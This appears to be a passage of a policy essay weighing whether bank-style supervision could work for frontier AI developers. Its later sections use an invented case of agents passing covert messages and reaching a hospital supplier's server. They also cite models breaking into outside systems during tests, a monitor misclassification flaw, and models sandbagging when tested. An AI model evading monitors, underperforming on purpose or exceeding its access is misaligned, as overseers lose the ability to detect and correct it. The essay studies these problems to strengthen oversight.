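Suppose examiners find that a developer is letting its newest model help build a successor without reliable monitoring. They draft an order that gives the company 30 days to fix the monitoring or stop the work. The chief executive complains to the president, who calls the supervisor's head and says to drop the order.

If a removable head refuses to withdraw the order, the president can appoint an acting replacement who will. The argument from elected control is weak here, because voters cannot punish an intervention they never hear about. If the examiners' findings are as confidential as those about banks, the public might learn of the call only after an accident.

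The president might have a good reason, such as a belief that the examiners have exaggerated the danger. But that reason should apply to any developer in the same position. The agency could publish a new policy that gives all of them more time, which would look much less like a favour than a secret exception for one company.

If the Federal Reserve's rules applied, the head could refuse and stay in office. The president would have to allege a cause unrelated to policy, explain the evidence and wait for a reply before dismissing the head. The case for protection is much stronger in this example, if the head wants to resist. Protection would not help if the head already deferred to the company, as the director of the Office of Thrift Supervision did to Washington Mutual.

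But an AI supervisor could not rely on that protection. If Congress wrote it into the law, the president could dismiss the head anyway, and the courts would probably uphold the dismissal under *Slaughter*. Safeguards around the head are more realistic. The examiners could keep their jobs and leave their finding on the record. The new head would have to sign a written explanation and send it to Congress, where members could make the matter public.

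The president could still get the order withdrawn. These safeguards would make the favour politically riskier, but they might not work quickly enough if the model caused harm within weeks.

### Gadinis's proposal for an independent standards board

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks this problem is a reason not to create a federal AI agency. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) responds to a post in which the president called a strong and smart president the only guardrail AI needs. He argues that after *Slaughter*, each of the main proposals for federal oversight would lead to an official the president could dismiss. He believes this is why AI executives say they want rules but fear the regulator.

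Gadinis points out that developers already have many of the procedures a regulator might demand. Microsoft's internal review of sensitive AI uses has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019. But he finds no independent check that companies follow their own procedures. He proposes a written standard for frontier developers and a group of auditors to verify that each developer complies.

His model is accounting. Professional bodies set up an international committee in 1973 to write accounting standards, and for about 25 years it was, in his words, a club. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, refused to recognise the committee's standards until the committee changed. In 2001 the standards board became independent of its industry funders. Members had to work for it full-time and cut ties with their firms, and a foundation outside their control paid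 their salaries. In 2009 a group of public regulators gained a veto over appointments but no say over the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the international standards. The United States uses its own board, which has a similar design.

If a board like this set an AI standard, the president could not rewrite it or dismiss the people who wrote it. But accounting standards matter in the United States largely because the SEC requires companies to follow them and can punish those that don't. The president can probably now remove SEC commissioners at will too. If the president told them to ignore one company's false accounts, the company might escape punishment even though the standard hadn't changed. An AI standard would have the same weakness if it relied on a federal agency for enforcement. Without such an agency, the board would need another way to make an unwilling developer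 admit auditors or stop a dangerous project.

Auditors can also be too lenient. Companies usually choose and pay them, and the accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved Enron's misleading accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001. Congress responded the next year by creating a public board to inspect auditors. An AI auditor would also be working to a standard that might not anticipate the most serious danger, whereas an examiner can follow up anything that looks unsafe.

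Gadinis's board would therefore work better alongside a public supervisor than in place of one. The supervisor could compel access and order repairs, and outsiders could compare its decisions with independently written standards. In the example of the unmonitored model, the president could still have the order withdrawn, but could not hide the company's failure if auditors had to publish whether each developer met the standard.

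## How well bank supervision has worked

The best studies suggest that supervision makes banks safer. Banks take more risk when they lose their examiners and less when examiners pay them extra attention. But supervisors sometimes fail badly. Examiners at Silicon Valley Bank documented a series of weaknesses for more than a year, and the bank still collapsed in March 2023.

### Why success is hard to measure

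The public record of supervision consists mostly of bank failures, because prevented failures are hard to identify. If an examiner talks a bank out of a reckless plan, the bank stays open and nobody can tell whether the plan would have ruined it. Since 1991, an inspector general has had to review any bank failure that costs the deposit insurance fund a material sum, now more than $50 million, but nobody reviews the cases where supervision may have prevented a failure.

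Tarullo points out that the reviewers also know the outcome, so a decision that was difficult but reasonable at the time can look foolish. They choose which facts to publish, and may want to shield some colleagues or blame others.

Supervisors spend more time on banks that are already in trouble, so closely watched banks tend to be riskier. Comparing them with lightly supervised banks therefore doesn't help much in judging whether supervision works. Researchers need cases in which some banks got more or less attention for reasons unrelated to their financial health.

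### The thrifts that lost their supervisors in 1983

The move of a regional thrift supervisor from Arkansas to Texas provided a natural experiment in supervision. In the early 1980s, thrifts answered to twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks. Examiners checked the thrifts' books against the rules, while supervisory agents at the regional banks judged the loans and the managers and pressed for corrections. The regional bank for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas was in Little Rock. Texas had wanted the bank since the 1950s, and it moved to Dallas in September 1983, mainly because Dallas was easier to reach.

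The move was hasty and the relocation packages were meagre. Of the 48 people in the supervision division, 37 resigned, including the chief. Only two of those who stayed were field agents, and they split almost 500 thrifts between them. Later in the decade, three thrifts was considered the most one supervisor should have. A federal order to reduce staff made it harder to recruit replacements, and normal supervision didn't return for about two years.

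*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) compared federally chartered thrifts in this district with those in the rest of the country. Both groups had to follow the same federal rules, so the comparison could separate the effect of supervision from that of regulation. The paper used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the unaffected group from the change in the affected one. For example, if risky lending rose by 6 percentage points in the district and by 1 point elsewhere, the estimated effect would be 5 points. Anything that changed both groups equally, such as a national recession, cancels out.

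The measure of risk was the combined share of assets in three kinds of property investment that thrifts had only recently gained wide freedom to make, including commercial property loans and loans to developers. Before the move, these investments followed parallel trends in the two groups. Afterwards, their share of assets rose about 3.5 percentage points more, on average, in the affected district, allowing for local economic conditions and differences between thrifts. By the end of 1985 the gap was more than 7 points.

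That increase was large relative to thrifts' capital, which averaged about 3.5 per cent of assets by the mid-1980s. A thrift with $100 million in assets would have had $3.5 million in capital and, at the peak of the effect, an extra $7 million in risky property. Losing half of that $7 million would have eliminated its capital.

The affected thrifts also grew 15 to 21 per cent more than the others. Their reported capital ratios improved slightly, but only because they made heavier use of permitted accounting devices, such as counting goodwill as capital. Without those items, their capital ratios fell by about 1 percentage point relative to other thrifts, so anyone who relied on the reported ratios would have wrongly thought these thrifts were getting safer.

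In early 1986 the other eleven districts lent 250 staff for a six-week round of examinations. The extra risk-taking stopped, even though the visiting examiners had no previous knowledge of the thrifts.

Falling oil prices don't seem to explain the increase in risk, although oil was important in Texas and Louisiana. A comparison of Arkansas with neighbouring Missouri, two states with little oil, showed a similar increase. The same test showed no effect on commercial banks that resembled the thrifts but had different supervisors. If the local economy had caused the change, it should have affected those banks too.

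Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the loss of supervision caused about 24 additional failures, which cost the thrifts' insurance fund $5.4 billion. These estimates are less certain than the rise in risky lending, because they assume that risky assets led to failure at the same rate in this district as elsewhere. Delays in closing thrifts made the failures more expensive. Failed thrifts in the district were about three times as likely as those elsewhere to have been below the minimum capital requirement a year before they closed. Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) reached the same broad conclusions in the published version, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*.

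This is strong evidence that having supervisors is much better than having almost none. It doesn't show what would happen if a team of 22 examiners at a large bank lost two people or gained ten. The thrifts had also just been given more freedom to make risky loans, so they had unusually good opportunities to misbehave.

Smaller reductions in contact seem to matter as well. *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks' Risk Taking?* (2017), a CLS Blue Sky Blog summary of a study, reports that banks borrowed more relative to their capital after a supervisor closed its nearby field office. The effect was stronger where the closure lengthened the drive between the bank and its supervisor. The proposed explanation is that nearby supervisors pick up information that isn't in the financial statements.

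### Extra attention for a district's largest banks

*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) studies what happens when examiners spend more time on banks they already supervise. It uses differences between the Federal Reserve's twelve districts, whose boundaries have barely changed since Congress created the system in 1913, although banking has moved. In 2014, the largest banking group in the New York district had $2.6 trillion in assets, while the largest in the St. Louis district had $26 billion. A bank that is among the largest in one district might therefore be unremarkable in another.

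One study used confidential records of examiners' hours from 2006 to 2014 to test whether each Federal Reserve Bank concentrates on the biggest banks in its district. Roughly the five largest banks in each district received more than twice the hours that their size, complexity, performance and ratings would predict. The study then matched each of these banks with similar banks in other districts that were not among the largest there, so differences between the matched banks should reflect the extra attention.

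The top-ranked banks had 15 to 25 per cent fewer bad loans as a share of their lending. If 2 per cent of an ordinary bank's loans were unpaid, the figure for its closely supervised match would be 1.5 to 1.7 per cent. The top-ranked banks' earnings were also steadier. A 20 per cent increase in examiners' hours was associated with a 9 to 10 per cent fall in the volatility of earnings, which reduced the risk of default as much as an extra 1.5 to 2 percentage points of capital would have. The difference in risk was larger in downturns, when bank failures do the most damage.

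The top-ranked banks did not grow significantly more slowly or make significantly less profit. The study offers little support for the common criticism that supervision reduces lending. The paper suggests that examiners may strengthen the position of a bank's own risk managers or pass on good practices from other banks, but its data can't show which happened, if either did.

Hirtle and colleagues admit that being the biggest bank in a region might make a bank safer for reasons other than supervision, such as facing less competition or having a more valuable business to protect. They controlled for some of these differences but couldn't rule them all out. The study also leaves out the very largest banks, whose supervision most resembles the proposals for AI developers, because no bank of comparable size ranks low enough in another district to serve as a match.

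All three authors worked at the New York Fed, and Kandrac and Schlusche worked at the Federal Reserve Board. Such ties are common in research on supervision, as Tarullo notes, because outsiders seldom get to see ratings and examiners' records.

### Two examiners rating the same bank

Examiners who spend the same time at a bank can still reach different conclusions. After a 1994 law, federal and state agencies began taking turns examining many state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this schedule to compare federal and state ratings from 1996 to 2010. Because the agencies alternated on a fixed schedule, federal examiners were no more likely than state examiners to arrive when a bank was in trouble, so any consistent difference in the ratings had to come from the examiners.

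"Inconsistent Regulators: Evidence from Banking" (Agarwal et al., 2014) found that federal examiners were almost twice as likely as state examiners to lower a bank's CAMELS rating. State examiners were more likely to raise it, which partly cancelled the federal downgrades. The two disagreed most about management, the component that leaves the most room for judgement. Banks also reported more bad loans, higher capital and lower profits when federal examiners were in charge. The paper suggests that the banks were correcting problems the federal examiners had identified.

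States whose examiners were especially lenient compared with federal ones had more bank failures, and their failed banks cost more to clean up. Banks with a large gap between their state and federal ratings were also more likely to fail later. Harsh examiners can be wrong, but these patterns suggest that lenient ones were putting off necessary corrections. Weak local economies could also explain part of the link with failures.

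Agarwal and colleagues found that state examiners were most lenient where unemployment was high. An official who worries about local jobs may hesitate to make a bank cut its lending. State agencies also had less money and fewer skilled staff.

The findings apply mainly to small, healthy banks. Only banks with one of the two best ratings could take part in the rotation, and in 1996 the average participant had between $95 million and $160 million in assets. Large banks have permanent teams of examiners, and more senior officials review their ratings, which might reduce the differences between examiners.

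### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups and their investors, grew far beyond that size. It quadrupled in a few years as venture capital poured into the industry. The Federal Reserve supervised both the bank and its parent. In April 2023, seven weeks after the bank failed, the Fed published a review led by Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision, along with many of the examiners' confidential letters to the bank.

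The bank put much of its customers' money into long-term government bonds and government-backed mortgage securities. These carried almost no risk of default, but their market price fell when interest rates rose. The bank's securities had an average duration of 6.2 years, so a 1-percentage-point rise in interest rates would cut their value by roughly 6.2 per cent. The bank had bought protection against rising rates but gave it up as rates rose.

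If depositors had stayed, the bank could have held the bonds until they paid out in full. But 94 per cent of its deposits were above the insurance limit, compared with about 45 per cent across the banking industry, and its depositors were concentrated in one sector. In 2022 venture capital became scarce, and start-ups began withdrawing money to pay their bills.

The rules allowed a bank of this size to leave most of the fall in its bonds' value out of its capital calculation. At the end of 2022 it looked well capitalised under those rules, reporting $15 billion in equity, its owners' stake. With its securities valued at market prices, its equity was minus $3 billion, so it was insolvent by this stricter measure.

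The review, the examiners' letters and Tarullo's account give this sequence:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2021 | The bank passed $100 billion in assets and moved to a team that supervised larger banks |
| Late 2021 | Examiners issued six findings on how it planned for and managed a shortage of cash |
| May 2022 | They issued three more, on the board's oversight, risk management and internal audit |
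| July 2022 | The bank fell short of a new requirement for cash and easily sold assets |
| Summer 2022 | Supervisors lowered its management rating, so it no longer counted as "well managed" |
| November 2022 | Examiners issued a finding on how it managed interest-rate risk |
| 8 March 2023 | The bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on securities and a plan to raise capital |
| 9 March 2023 | Customers withdrew more than $40 billion |
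| 10 March 2023 | Regulators closed the bank, which had expected to lose another $100 billion that day |

The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Examiners had clearly noticed that it was badly run, but they were much worse at judging how dangerous that was.

According to Tarullo, supervisors concentrated on the bank's procedures for managing liquidity and paid too little attention to how much cash it could actually raise. The bank's growing holdings of government bonds seem to have reassured them, because the borrowers were unlikely to default. They apparently did not consider how little the bonds would fetch if the bank had to sell them after interest rates rose. When the bank missed the liquidity requirement in July 2022, its managers called the shortfall "operational" rather than "real", and supervisors took no action.

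Supervisors were also slow to act on warnings they understood. When the bank's own models produced worrying results, the bank changed the models' assumptions rather than its business. Tarullo finds it hard to imagine a clearer warning. The bank also had no chief risk officer for most of the year before it failed. Yet the examiners' concerns did not lead to a formal order.

Barr's review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure blamed the bank's managers first, but also a change in Federal Reserve policy after 2018 that weakened the rules for banks of its size and encouraged supervisors to be less assertive. Staff felt they needed more evidence before they could act. The Federal Reserve's inspector general found signs that senior officials had made formal action harder to start. The later review that Bowman commissioned put more weight on divided responsibility within the Federal Reserve, which is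 compatible with the earlier explanations. The published reviews contain little about who argued for tougher action in internal meetings or who overruled them.

Earlier action might have saved the bank. In late 2021 it could still have sold long-term bonds at a modest loss or bought new protection against rising rates. By early 2023 the losses were so large that dealing with them publicly helped start the run. Customers withdrew roughly a quarter of the bank's deposits in one day, so examiners who had waited for a visible crisis would have had no time to respond.

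### Tarullo's explanation for recurring failures

Tarullo, who oversaw bank supervision as a Federal Reserve governor from 2009 to 2017, believes supervision usually works fairly well but will keep failing from time to time, even under leaders who want it to be strict. He doesn't think Silicon Valley Bank's failure was a freak event.

Politics is part of the reason, because in normal times almost everyone wants banks to lend more. In January 2006 the federal agencies proposed guidance to curb risky lending on commercial property, and members of Congress from both parties complained that it would hurt growth. More than 500 banks failed over the following years, many of them with heavy losses on commercial property.

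Supervising large banks has become harder. Between 1999 and 2024, the combined assets of the five largest US banking groups rose from about $2.3 trillion to $13.2 trillion, more than tripling after inflation. The number of examiners at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency rose by only about 27 per cent. Large banks now trade complicated financial contracts that few examiners fully understand.

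Tarullo's most original argument is that career concerns discourage examiners from investigating problems that aren't on their checklist. An agency's leaders can't watch every examiner, so they set priorities, and they keep adding new ones to the old until examiners have a long checklist. An examiner who works through the list is safe from criticism, but one who spends three weeks on an unlisted concern may neglect a listed item, and a superior may then dismiss the concern. If the bank finds out that the concern was dismissed, it may stop taking the examiner seriously.

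Fear of missing a future failure ought to push examiners the other way. Tarullo has asked many supervisors about this over the years, and they generally replied that a failure was unlikely and far off, whereas ignoring the leadership's priorities would hurt their careers immediately.

Long checklists would explain why banks complain about trivial findings while examiners miss the risk that ruins a bank. Examiners write up small faults in the areas listed to show they are doing their job, and run out of time for anything unusual. This pattern fits what happened at Silicon Valley Bank. But Tarullo admits his survey of supervisors was unscientific, and nobody has measured how much a longer checklist reduces the chance of finding a new danger.

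### Tarullo's remedies

Tarullo would accept somewhat higher capital requirements, but he thinks rules strict enough to replace bank examiners would cut lending sharply or drive it to firms outside the banking system. He is also sceptical of paying examiners bonuses linked to the price of a bank's shares and debt. Market prices don't reflect problems that investors can't see, and a bank may fail long after the responsible examiner has left.

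He sees more value in a fixed procedure for examiners who want to take tougher action, with named officials who must decide by a deadline. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, suggested something similar in 2024. At Silicon Valley Bank, such a procedure would at least have left a record of who delayed. Publishing more of what examiners find might also help a little, but it can't reveal risks they have missed, and examiners might respond by putting less in writing.

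Tarullo's preferred long-term remedy is for an agency to build its own AI model and give it banks' financial data, examiners' confidential records and outside analysis. The model would look for unusual patterns, including risks that aren't on anyone's checklist. Examiners would have to investigate each warning and record their decision, and any superior who changed the decision would have to record that too. The model would keep flagging unpopular concerns that examiners might not raise for fear of harming their careers.

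He concedes that this is speculative. Silicon Valley Bank is another reason for caution, because a Federal Reserve model in Washington had already indicated a possible liquidity problem at the bank and nobody followed up. Better software would have made little difference unless someone had been required to respond to the warning. The written record may be the more useful half of the proposal, and agencies could introduce it now.

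### Testing the claim of regulatory capture

Many people explain weak supervision more simply as regulatory capture, where officials come to serve the banks they oversee. Examiners might go easy on a bank because they hope it will hire them, or they might spend so long among bankers that they start to see risk as bankers do.

After the thrift crisis of the 1980s, the economist Edward Kane argued that senior officials had kept insolvent thrifts open until they left government, because a wave of closures would have damaged their reputations and their chances of a well-paid job. Tarullo thinks this explanation leaves out too much. Congress was also pressing officials to keep thrifts open, and many ordinary examiners had no plans to leave and no power over closures.

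In 2014, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi used a large collection of regulators' published CVs to test the argument that banks reward lenient regulators with jobs. They found that more regulators moved to private jobs when enforcement was intense, whereas the argument predicts more moves when enforcement is weak. This fits what they call "regulatory schooling", in which banks hire former regulators for their understanding of demanding rules, which banks need most when enforcement is strict.

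The study tracked general movements between jobs, so it can't rule out that individual examiners did banks favours. Regulatory schooling could also create a bad incentive, because officials whose expertise is valuable to banks might prefer complicated rules.

Agarwal and colleagues also found no evidence that the revolving door explained why state examiners were more lenient. In an earlier version of *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012) wrote that capture by local industry could explain some of the differences between states. The later version emphasizes concern for the local economy and a lack of resources. An examiner who wants to protect local jobs may be as lenient with a bank as one who wants to work there, but a ban on taking bank jobs would affect only the second.

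The evidence for a shared outlook is more direct, though it comes mostly from interviews. In 2009 the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much before the financial crisis. Beim's team interviewed about two dozen people, mostly from the New York Fed, who described a habit of deferring to banks and a culture in which people were afraid to speak up. One said they saw capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. The New York Fed didn't publish the report, which came out later through the official inquiry into the crisis.

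Beim's interviewees spoke about only one institution, and they were looking for reasons for a disaster they had just lived through. Some of what they described was staff keeping quiet for fear of their own bosses, rather than capture by banks. This fear may weaken supervision in the same way as sympathy with bankers. The report's evidence of it supports Tarullo's account of examiners' careers.

A January 2019 GAO study of the OCC's defences against regulatory capture found that they could be improved (GAO-19-69, *OCC Could Better Address Risk of Regulatory Capture*). The study examined whether capture could happen, so it doesn't establish how often it did.

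The evidence that examiners trade leniency for jobs at banks is weak. A more plausible problem is that examiners defer too much to the banks they supervise, especially where an agency's leaders encourage it, as they did at the Office of Thrift Supervision when it oversaw Washington Mutual.

### Safeguards and what they cost

The Federal Reserve and the OCC generally move the lead examiner at a large bank after about five years. A new examiner has no friendships or past judgements to protect, but needs time to learn how the bank works, and managers can take advantage of that. The 1986 examinations of thrifts suggest that examiners who don't know an institution can still be effective, at least when the problems are large and the institution is fairly simple. A global bank would probably take much longer to understand.

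Under a 2004 law, senior examiners must wait a year after leaving their agency before working for a bank they recently examined. This removes the most obvious temptation to go easy on a bank in the hope of a job there, but it doesn't stop examiners from coming to share bankers' outlook. The wait also makes examining less attractive to people who might want to work in banking later, and agencies already struggle to recruit experts. If Lucca, Seru and Trebbi are right about why banks hire examiners, the law also delays some hiring that would make banks better at following the rules.

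Horizontal examinations expose habits that one bank's examiners have come to accept. But examiners may treat the most common practice as the correct one and make every bank copy it, even where another method works just as well. Tarullo partly accepts this criticism, but he thinks the Federal Reserve overreacted in April 2026, when it began to require specific approval for each horizontal examination. Without these examinations, examiners may not notice a risk building up at many banks at once.

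Overlapping agencies give a second group of officials a chance to catch what the first group missed. They also duplicate work for banks, and the 1994 law let agencies take turns to reduce this. Agarwal and colleagues found that supervision became more lenient when banks moved from joint examinations to alternating ones. A lenient examiner may undo the work of a strict one who visits only every other year. Banks may also use the differences between agencies to choose a charter with a more lenient supervisor. Overlap works best if both agencies can see the same files at the same time, which the FDIC could not do at Washington Mutual.

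In peer review, supervisors from other teams challenge a team's conclusions. The Federal Reserve built an elaborate version after the 2008 crisis for the eight US banks whose failure could do the most damage worldwide. Senior supervisors from several Reserve Banks sit on a central committee with economists and financial market specialists, and five smaller committees coordinate the daily work. Examiners can raise a worry informally before they are sure of it, which lowers the risk to their careers. Tarullo thinks this system is better at spotting new dangers than the ones used for other banks. But it needs many experienced people, and some participants told him it had grown rigid. Reviews also take time, and Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors did not have enough of it.

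Agencies can also assign one member of a team to make the best case against its conclusion, whatever that person privately thinks. At Silicon Valley Bank, the dissenter might have argued that most of the depositors would leave in a week, and the team would have had to work out how much the bonds would sell for. Dissent should do less harm to an examiner's career when it is assigned. None of the studies described here tests whether assigned dissent works in bank supervision. It takes up an experienced examiner's time, and colleagues may learn to listen politely to the objections and carry on as before. To prevent that, agencies could require a senior official to answer the main objection in writing before the team closes the matter, though this would slow the decision.

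## Does the case for supervising banks carry over to AI developers?

*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* sets a demanding test. Wills argues that a government should supervise an industry only if no other kind of regulation would achieve its aim, the aim matters more than the dangers of official discretion, and supervision could succeed. For AI developers, passing that test depends on six premises:

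1. A developer's failures can badly harm people outside the company.
2. The risks change faster than governments can write rules, and many arise between product releases.
3. The important facts lie inside the company, which can also prepare for predictable tests.
4. Examiners can tell safe practice from unsafe practice.
5. They can intervene in time to prevent the harm.
6. The companies are few and within reach of the law.

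An invented case helps to test them. Suppose a developer starts using a new model internally in early March and plans to sell it in September. Copies of the model work as agents that write code, run experiments and help train its successor. In the last week of March, the company's monitor, a program that checks what the agents do, raises a warning. Some agents appear to be passing messages between projects the company meant to keep apart, and one has connected to a hospital supplier's server. The safety team wants to stop the agents, but the research managers think the warning is a false alarm and don't want to lose time.

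### 1. Failure harms outsiders

A failing bank can hurt people who had no say in its decisions. AI models have already harmed bystanders, though on a much smaller scale. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes similar incidents at two other developers. During cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's models got into the live systems of three organisations, and one of Meta's models compromised another company's systems. In each case, a badly configured test environment had let the model reach the internet.

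Sceptics can reply that banks accept oversight as part of a bargain. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing (2019), chairman Mike Crapo said that banks receive deposit insurance and access to Federal Reserve loans, and that regulators supervise them in exchange. AI developers get neither benefit, so on this view the government has no better claim to inspect them than to inspect any other software company.

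But protecting the insurance fund is only one of the two main reasons policymakers give for regulating banks so heavily. The other doesn't depend on any bargain. Michel (2025), in testimony to Congress that criticised both reasons, described it as a fear that widespread bank failures would destabilise the whole economy.

Tahyar (2025) told Congress that bank examination is much older than federal deposit insurance, and dated the first formal system to New York in 1829. But the New York law that year also created a fund to repay the creditors of failed banks, which weakens the example. Meat inspection is a better example of supervision without insurance. Federal inspectors work inside slaughterhouses, and the government doesn't insure the owners' debts in return. The owners accept inspection because they could not lawfully sell most meat without it.

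An AI supervisor would have less leverage than a bank supervisor. The FDIC can threaten to end a bank's deposit insurance, but AI developers receive no comparable benefit that a supervisor could withdraw. Wills suggests that the law could forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. The supervisor could then threaten to withdraw permission to build the model.

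The hospital supplier in the invented case has never bought anything from the developer, so it has no contract it could use to demand better monitoring. The premise holds for that kind of harm. The claim that AI could do as much damage as a banking crisis is still a forecast. Amodei wrote in 2026 that the risks are "clearly here" and called for binding regulation that goes beyond disclosure. The known incidents support the narrower claim that models can break into other organisations' computers without anyone telling them to.

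### 2. Risks change faster than rules

Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, has said that early AI rules may miss their target or distort the technology, but that "if you go too late things can get out of control" (The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026)). A United Nations scientific panel calls this timing problem the "evidence dilemma", because the technology may have moved on by the time governments have enough evidence to write a rule (UNRIC's *AI explained*). US bank regulators have run into the same problem with banks' own use of AI, and have signalled that progress is too fast for definitive guidance (Stanley, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (2026)).

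Rules that apply when a product goes on sale also miss what happens before then. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) notes that the European Union's AI Act imposes some duties while a company is still developing a model, but largely leaves out tools the company never means to sell. California requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. If the hypothetical developer sent its last summary a week before the warning, the next would be due almost three months after the warning, though the company might decide that the warning called for a separate incident report.

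A legislature could close part of this gap with an ordinary rule requiring developers to test each model before using it internally. But developers keep changing a model after the test, and may train it further, connect it to other software or give it new permissions. In the invented case, the model had no internet access when it passed its tests in February. In March a research team gave it access so that it could download software. A test of the model alone would have missed the danger. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) essay on entity-based regulation makes the related point that powerful AI systems now combine several models with other software and hardware.

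The harder objection is that supervisors are slow too. The New York Fed's findings at the largest banks it supervises took more than a year to close, on average, whereas Mehta says AI advances in cycles of weeks to quarters. If an examiner gave the invented developer six months to fix its monitoring, the same time the invented bank had to address its liquidity finding, the deadline would fall at about the time the model went on sale.

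Supervisors could at least act faster than rule-writers. Menand (2021) points out in *Why Supervise Banks?* that lawmakers designed the bank agencies to work informally, but usually expect other agencies to rely on general rules and formal proceedings. An examiner can call the head of research on the day of the warning. The second premise therefore supports continuous oversight, but an AI supervisor that copied the bank examiners' timetable would lose much of the benefit.

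### 3. The facts lie inside the firm

To make sense of the warning, an outsider would need to know what the company had told the agents to do, which systems they could reach and how much of their activity the monitor covered. The company does not publish any of this. Charnock and colleagues give an example from Anthropic, where an evaluator found that changing a single setting made the company's software misclassify its agents' activity, so the monitors were much less likely to check it. The evaluator called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems.

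Research on banks also suggests that inside access is useful. Columbia SIPA's *Supervision Matters* (2026), a set of conference slides, summarises work showing that banks' ratings reflect both public data and information from examiners that the public doesn't have. On-site examinations make the ratings more informative.

Companies can also learn to pass a fixed test. International rules let some banks use their own models to calculate how risky their assets are, and some of those banks chose assumptions that lowered their capital requirements. Regulators responded by setting a floor on the models' results. If the standard formula gives a bank $100 billion of risk-weighted assets, the bank's own model can't bring the figure below $72.5 billion.

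The hypothetical developer could game a fixed test just as easily. If it had to report how many warnings its monitor raised each month, it could make the monitor less sensitive and cut the number by four-fifths without changing anything the agents did. An examiner who could see the monitor's settings would notice the change.

Unlike a bank's loans, an AI model can change its behaviour when it is examined, which creates a problem for supervisors that they don't have with banks. Mehta cites experiments in which models recognised that they were being tested and deliberately did worse.

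But inside access can't show examiners what the company itself doesn't know. *Supervising what you cannot inspect* (Juneja and Sane, 2026), a paper about banks that use AI, argues that even the bank running a model can't fully inspect it. The paper proposes that supervisors examine how the system behaves in use. The bank would record each decision, the version of the model that made it and any time a person overruled it. An AI developer could keep similar records of its agents. These would show examiners what the agents had done, but not what they might do in untested situations.

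Inside access also creates a security risk, because an examiner could leak secrets or become a target for hackers. The European Central Bank's on-site inspectors work in lockable rooms and can read a bank's systems but not alter them. Charnock and colleagues argue that similar arrangements at an AI company can be safer than giving outsiders the same access over the internet. Each extra person with access still adds to the risk of theft.

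### 4. Examiners can tell safe from unsafe

Bank examiners start with the capital ratio, which means roughly the same thing at every bank and can be checked by an auditor. The ratio can mislead, as it did at Silicon Valley Bank, but it gives examiners and managers a definite figure to argue about. AI has no agreed equivalent. Mehta points out that a model's capability doesn't appear on a balance sheet and that auditors have no accounting identity to check.

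Mehta proposes three substitutes. The first, Effective Compute-at-Risk, estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

Effective Compute-at-Risk = C × A × R

C is the effective computing power used to train the model. A is the model's autonomy and R is its reach into other systems, both on a scale from 0 to 1. If C is 100 units, A is 0.8 and R is 0.1, the score (C × A × R) is 8. But another examiner might reasonably put autonomy at 0.4, and estimates of reach might run from 0.05 to 0.2. The same model's score could then be anywhere from 2 to 16, an eightfold range.

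The second measure counts the hours that experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, and gives more weight to independent experts with deeper access. With Mehta's illustrative weights, 200 hours with full access count as much as 1,000 hours of testing from outside. The third scores how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. A model with a high damage score, little testing or inconsistent behaviour would face tighter controls.

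Mehta accepts that a critic could call these measures "estimates layered on estimates" that give false assurance, and answers that governments should test them in exercises before relying on them. Until then, a supervisor could use the scores to decide where to look first, but not to declare a model safe.

Without a reliable measure of risk, examiners' judgments may be guesses. Supporters of supervision answer that uncertainty is a reason for flexible oversight. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that governments begin with broad principles and close oversight, and write more detailed rules as they learn. A detailed rule written before anyone knows the right one will probably be wrong, whereas an examiner can change approach.

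This reply only partly succeeds, because it doesn't show that examiners can recognise poor safety practice. If they can, it gives a good reason to prefer them to detailed rules. Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at setting detailed rules, and they accept that a more rule-based approach might be preferable if their assumptions are wrong. GDN Online quotes Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the United Nations panel, as saying that AI capabilities are outpacing scientific understanding, a gap that affects examiners as much as anyone.

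The hypothetical warning shows what examiners could and couldn't judge. Suppose the agents carry out 100,000 tasks a week and break the company's rules in 20 of them. The monitor catches 80 per cent of the violations, or 16, and misses the other four. It also wrongly flags one in every thousand tasks that break no rules, or about 100. The safety team therefore gets about 116 warnings a week. Only about one in seven is real, so the research managers have good reason to suspect that any given warning is a false alarm, but it would be reckless for them to assume so.

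An examiner could find out whether anyone reads the 116 warnings and how long that takes, and could plant 50 harmless violations to count how many the monitor catches. Neither check requires a theory of what makes a model safe. But the examiner might still be unable to tell whether the agents passed messages because of a careless instruction or because they had developed aims of their own. The fourth premise is therefore plausible for a company's controls but much weaker for the model itself.

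Bank examiners also mostly judge controls, but if they misjudge them, the bank's capital can absorb some of the losses. An AI developer has no similar protection if a mistaken judgement allows a model to escape.

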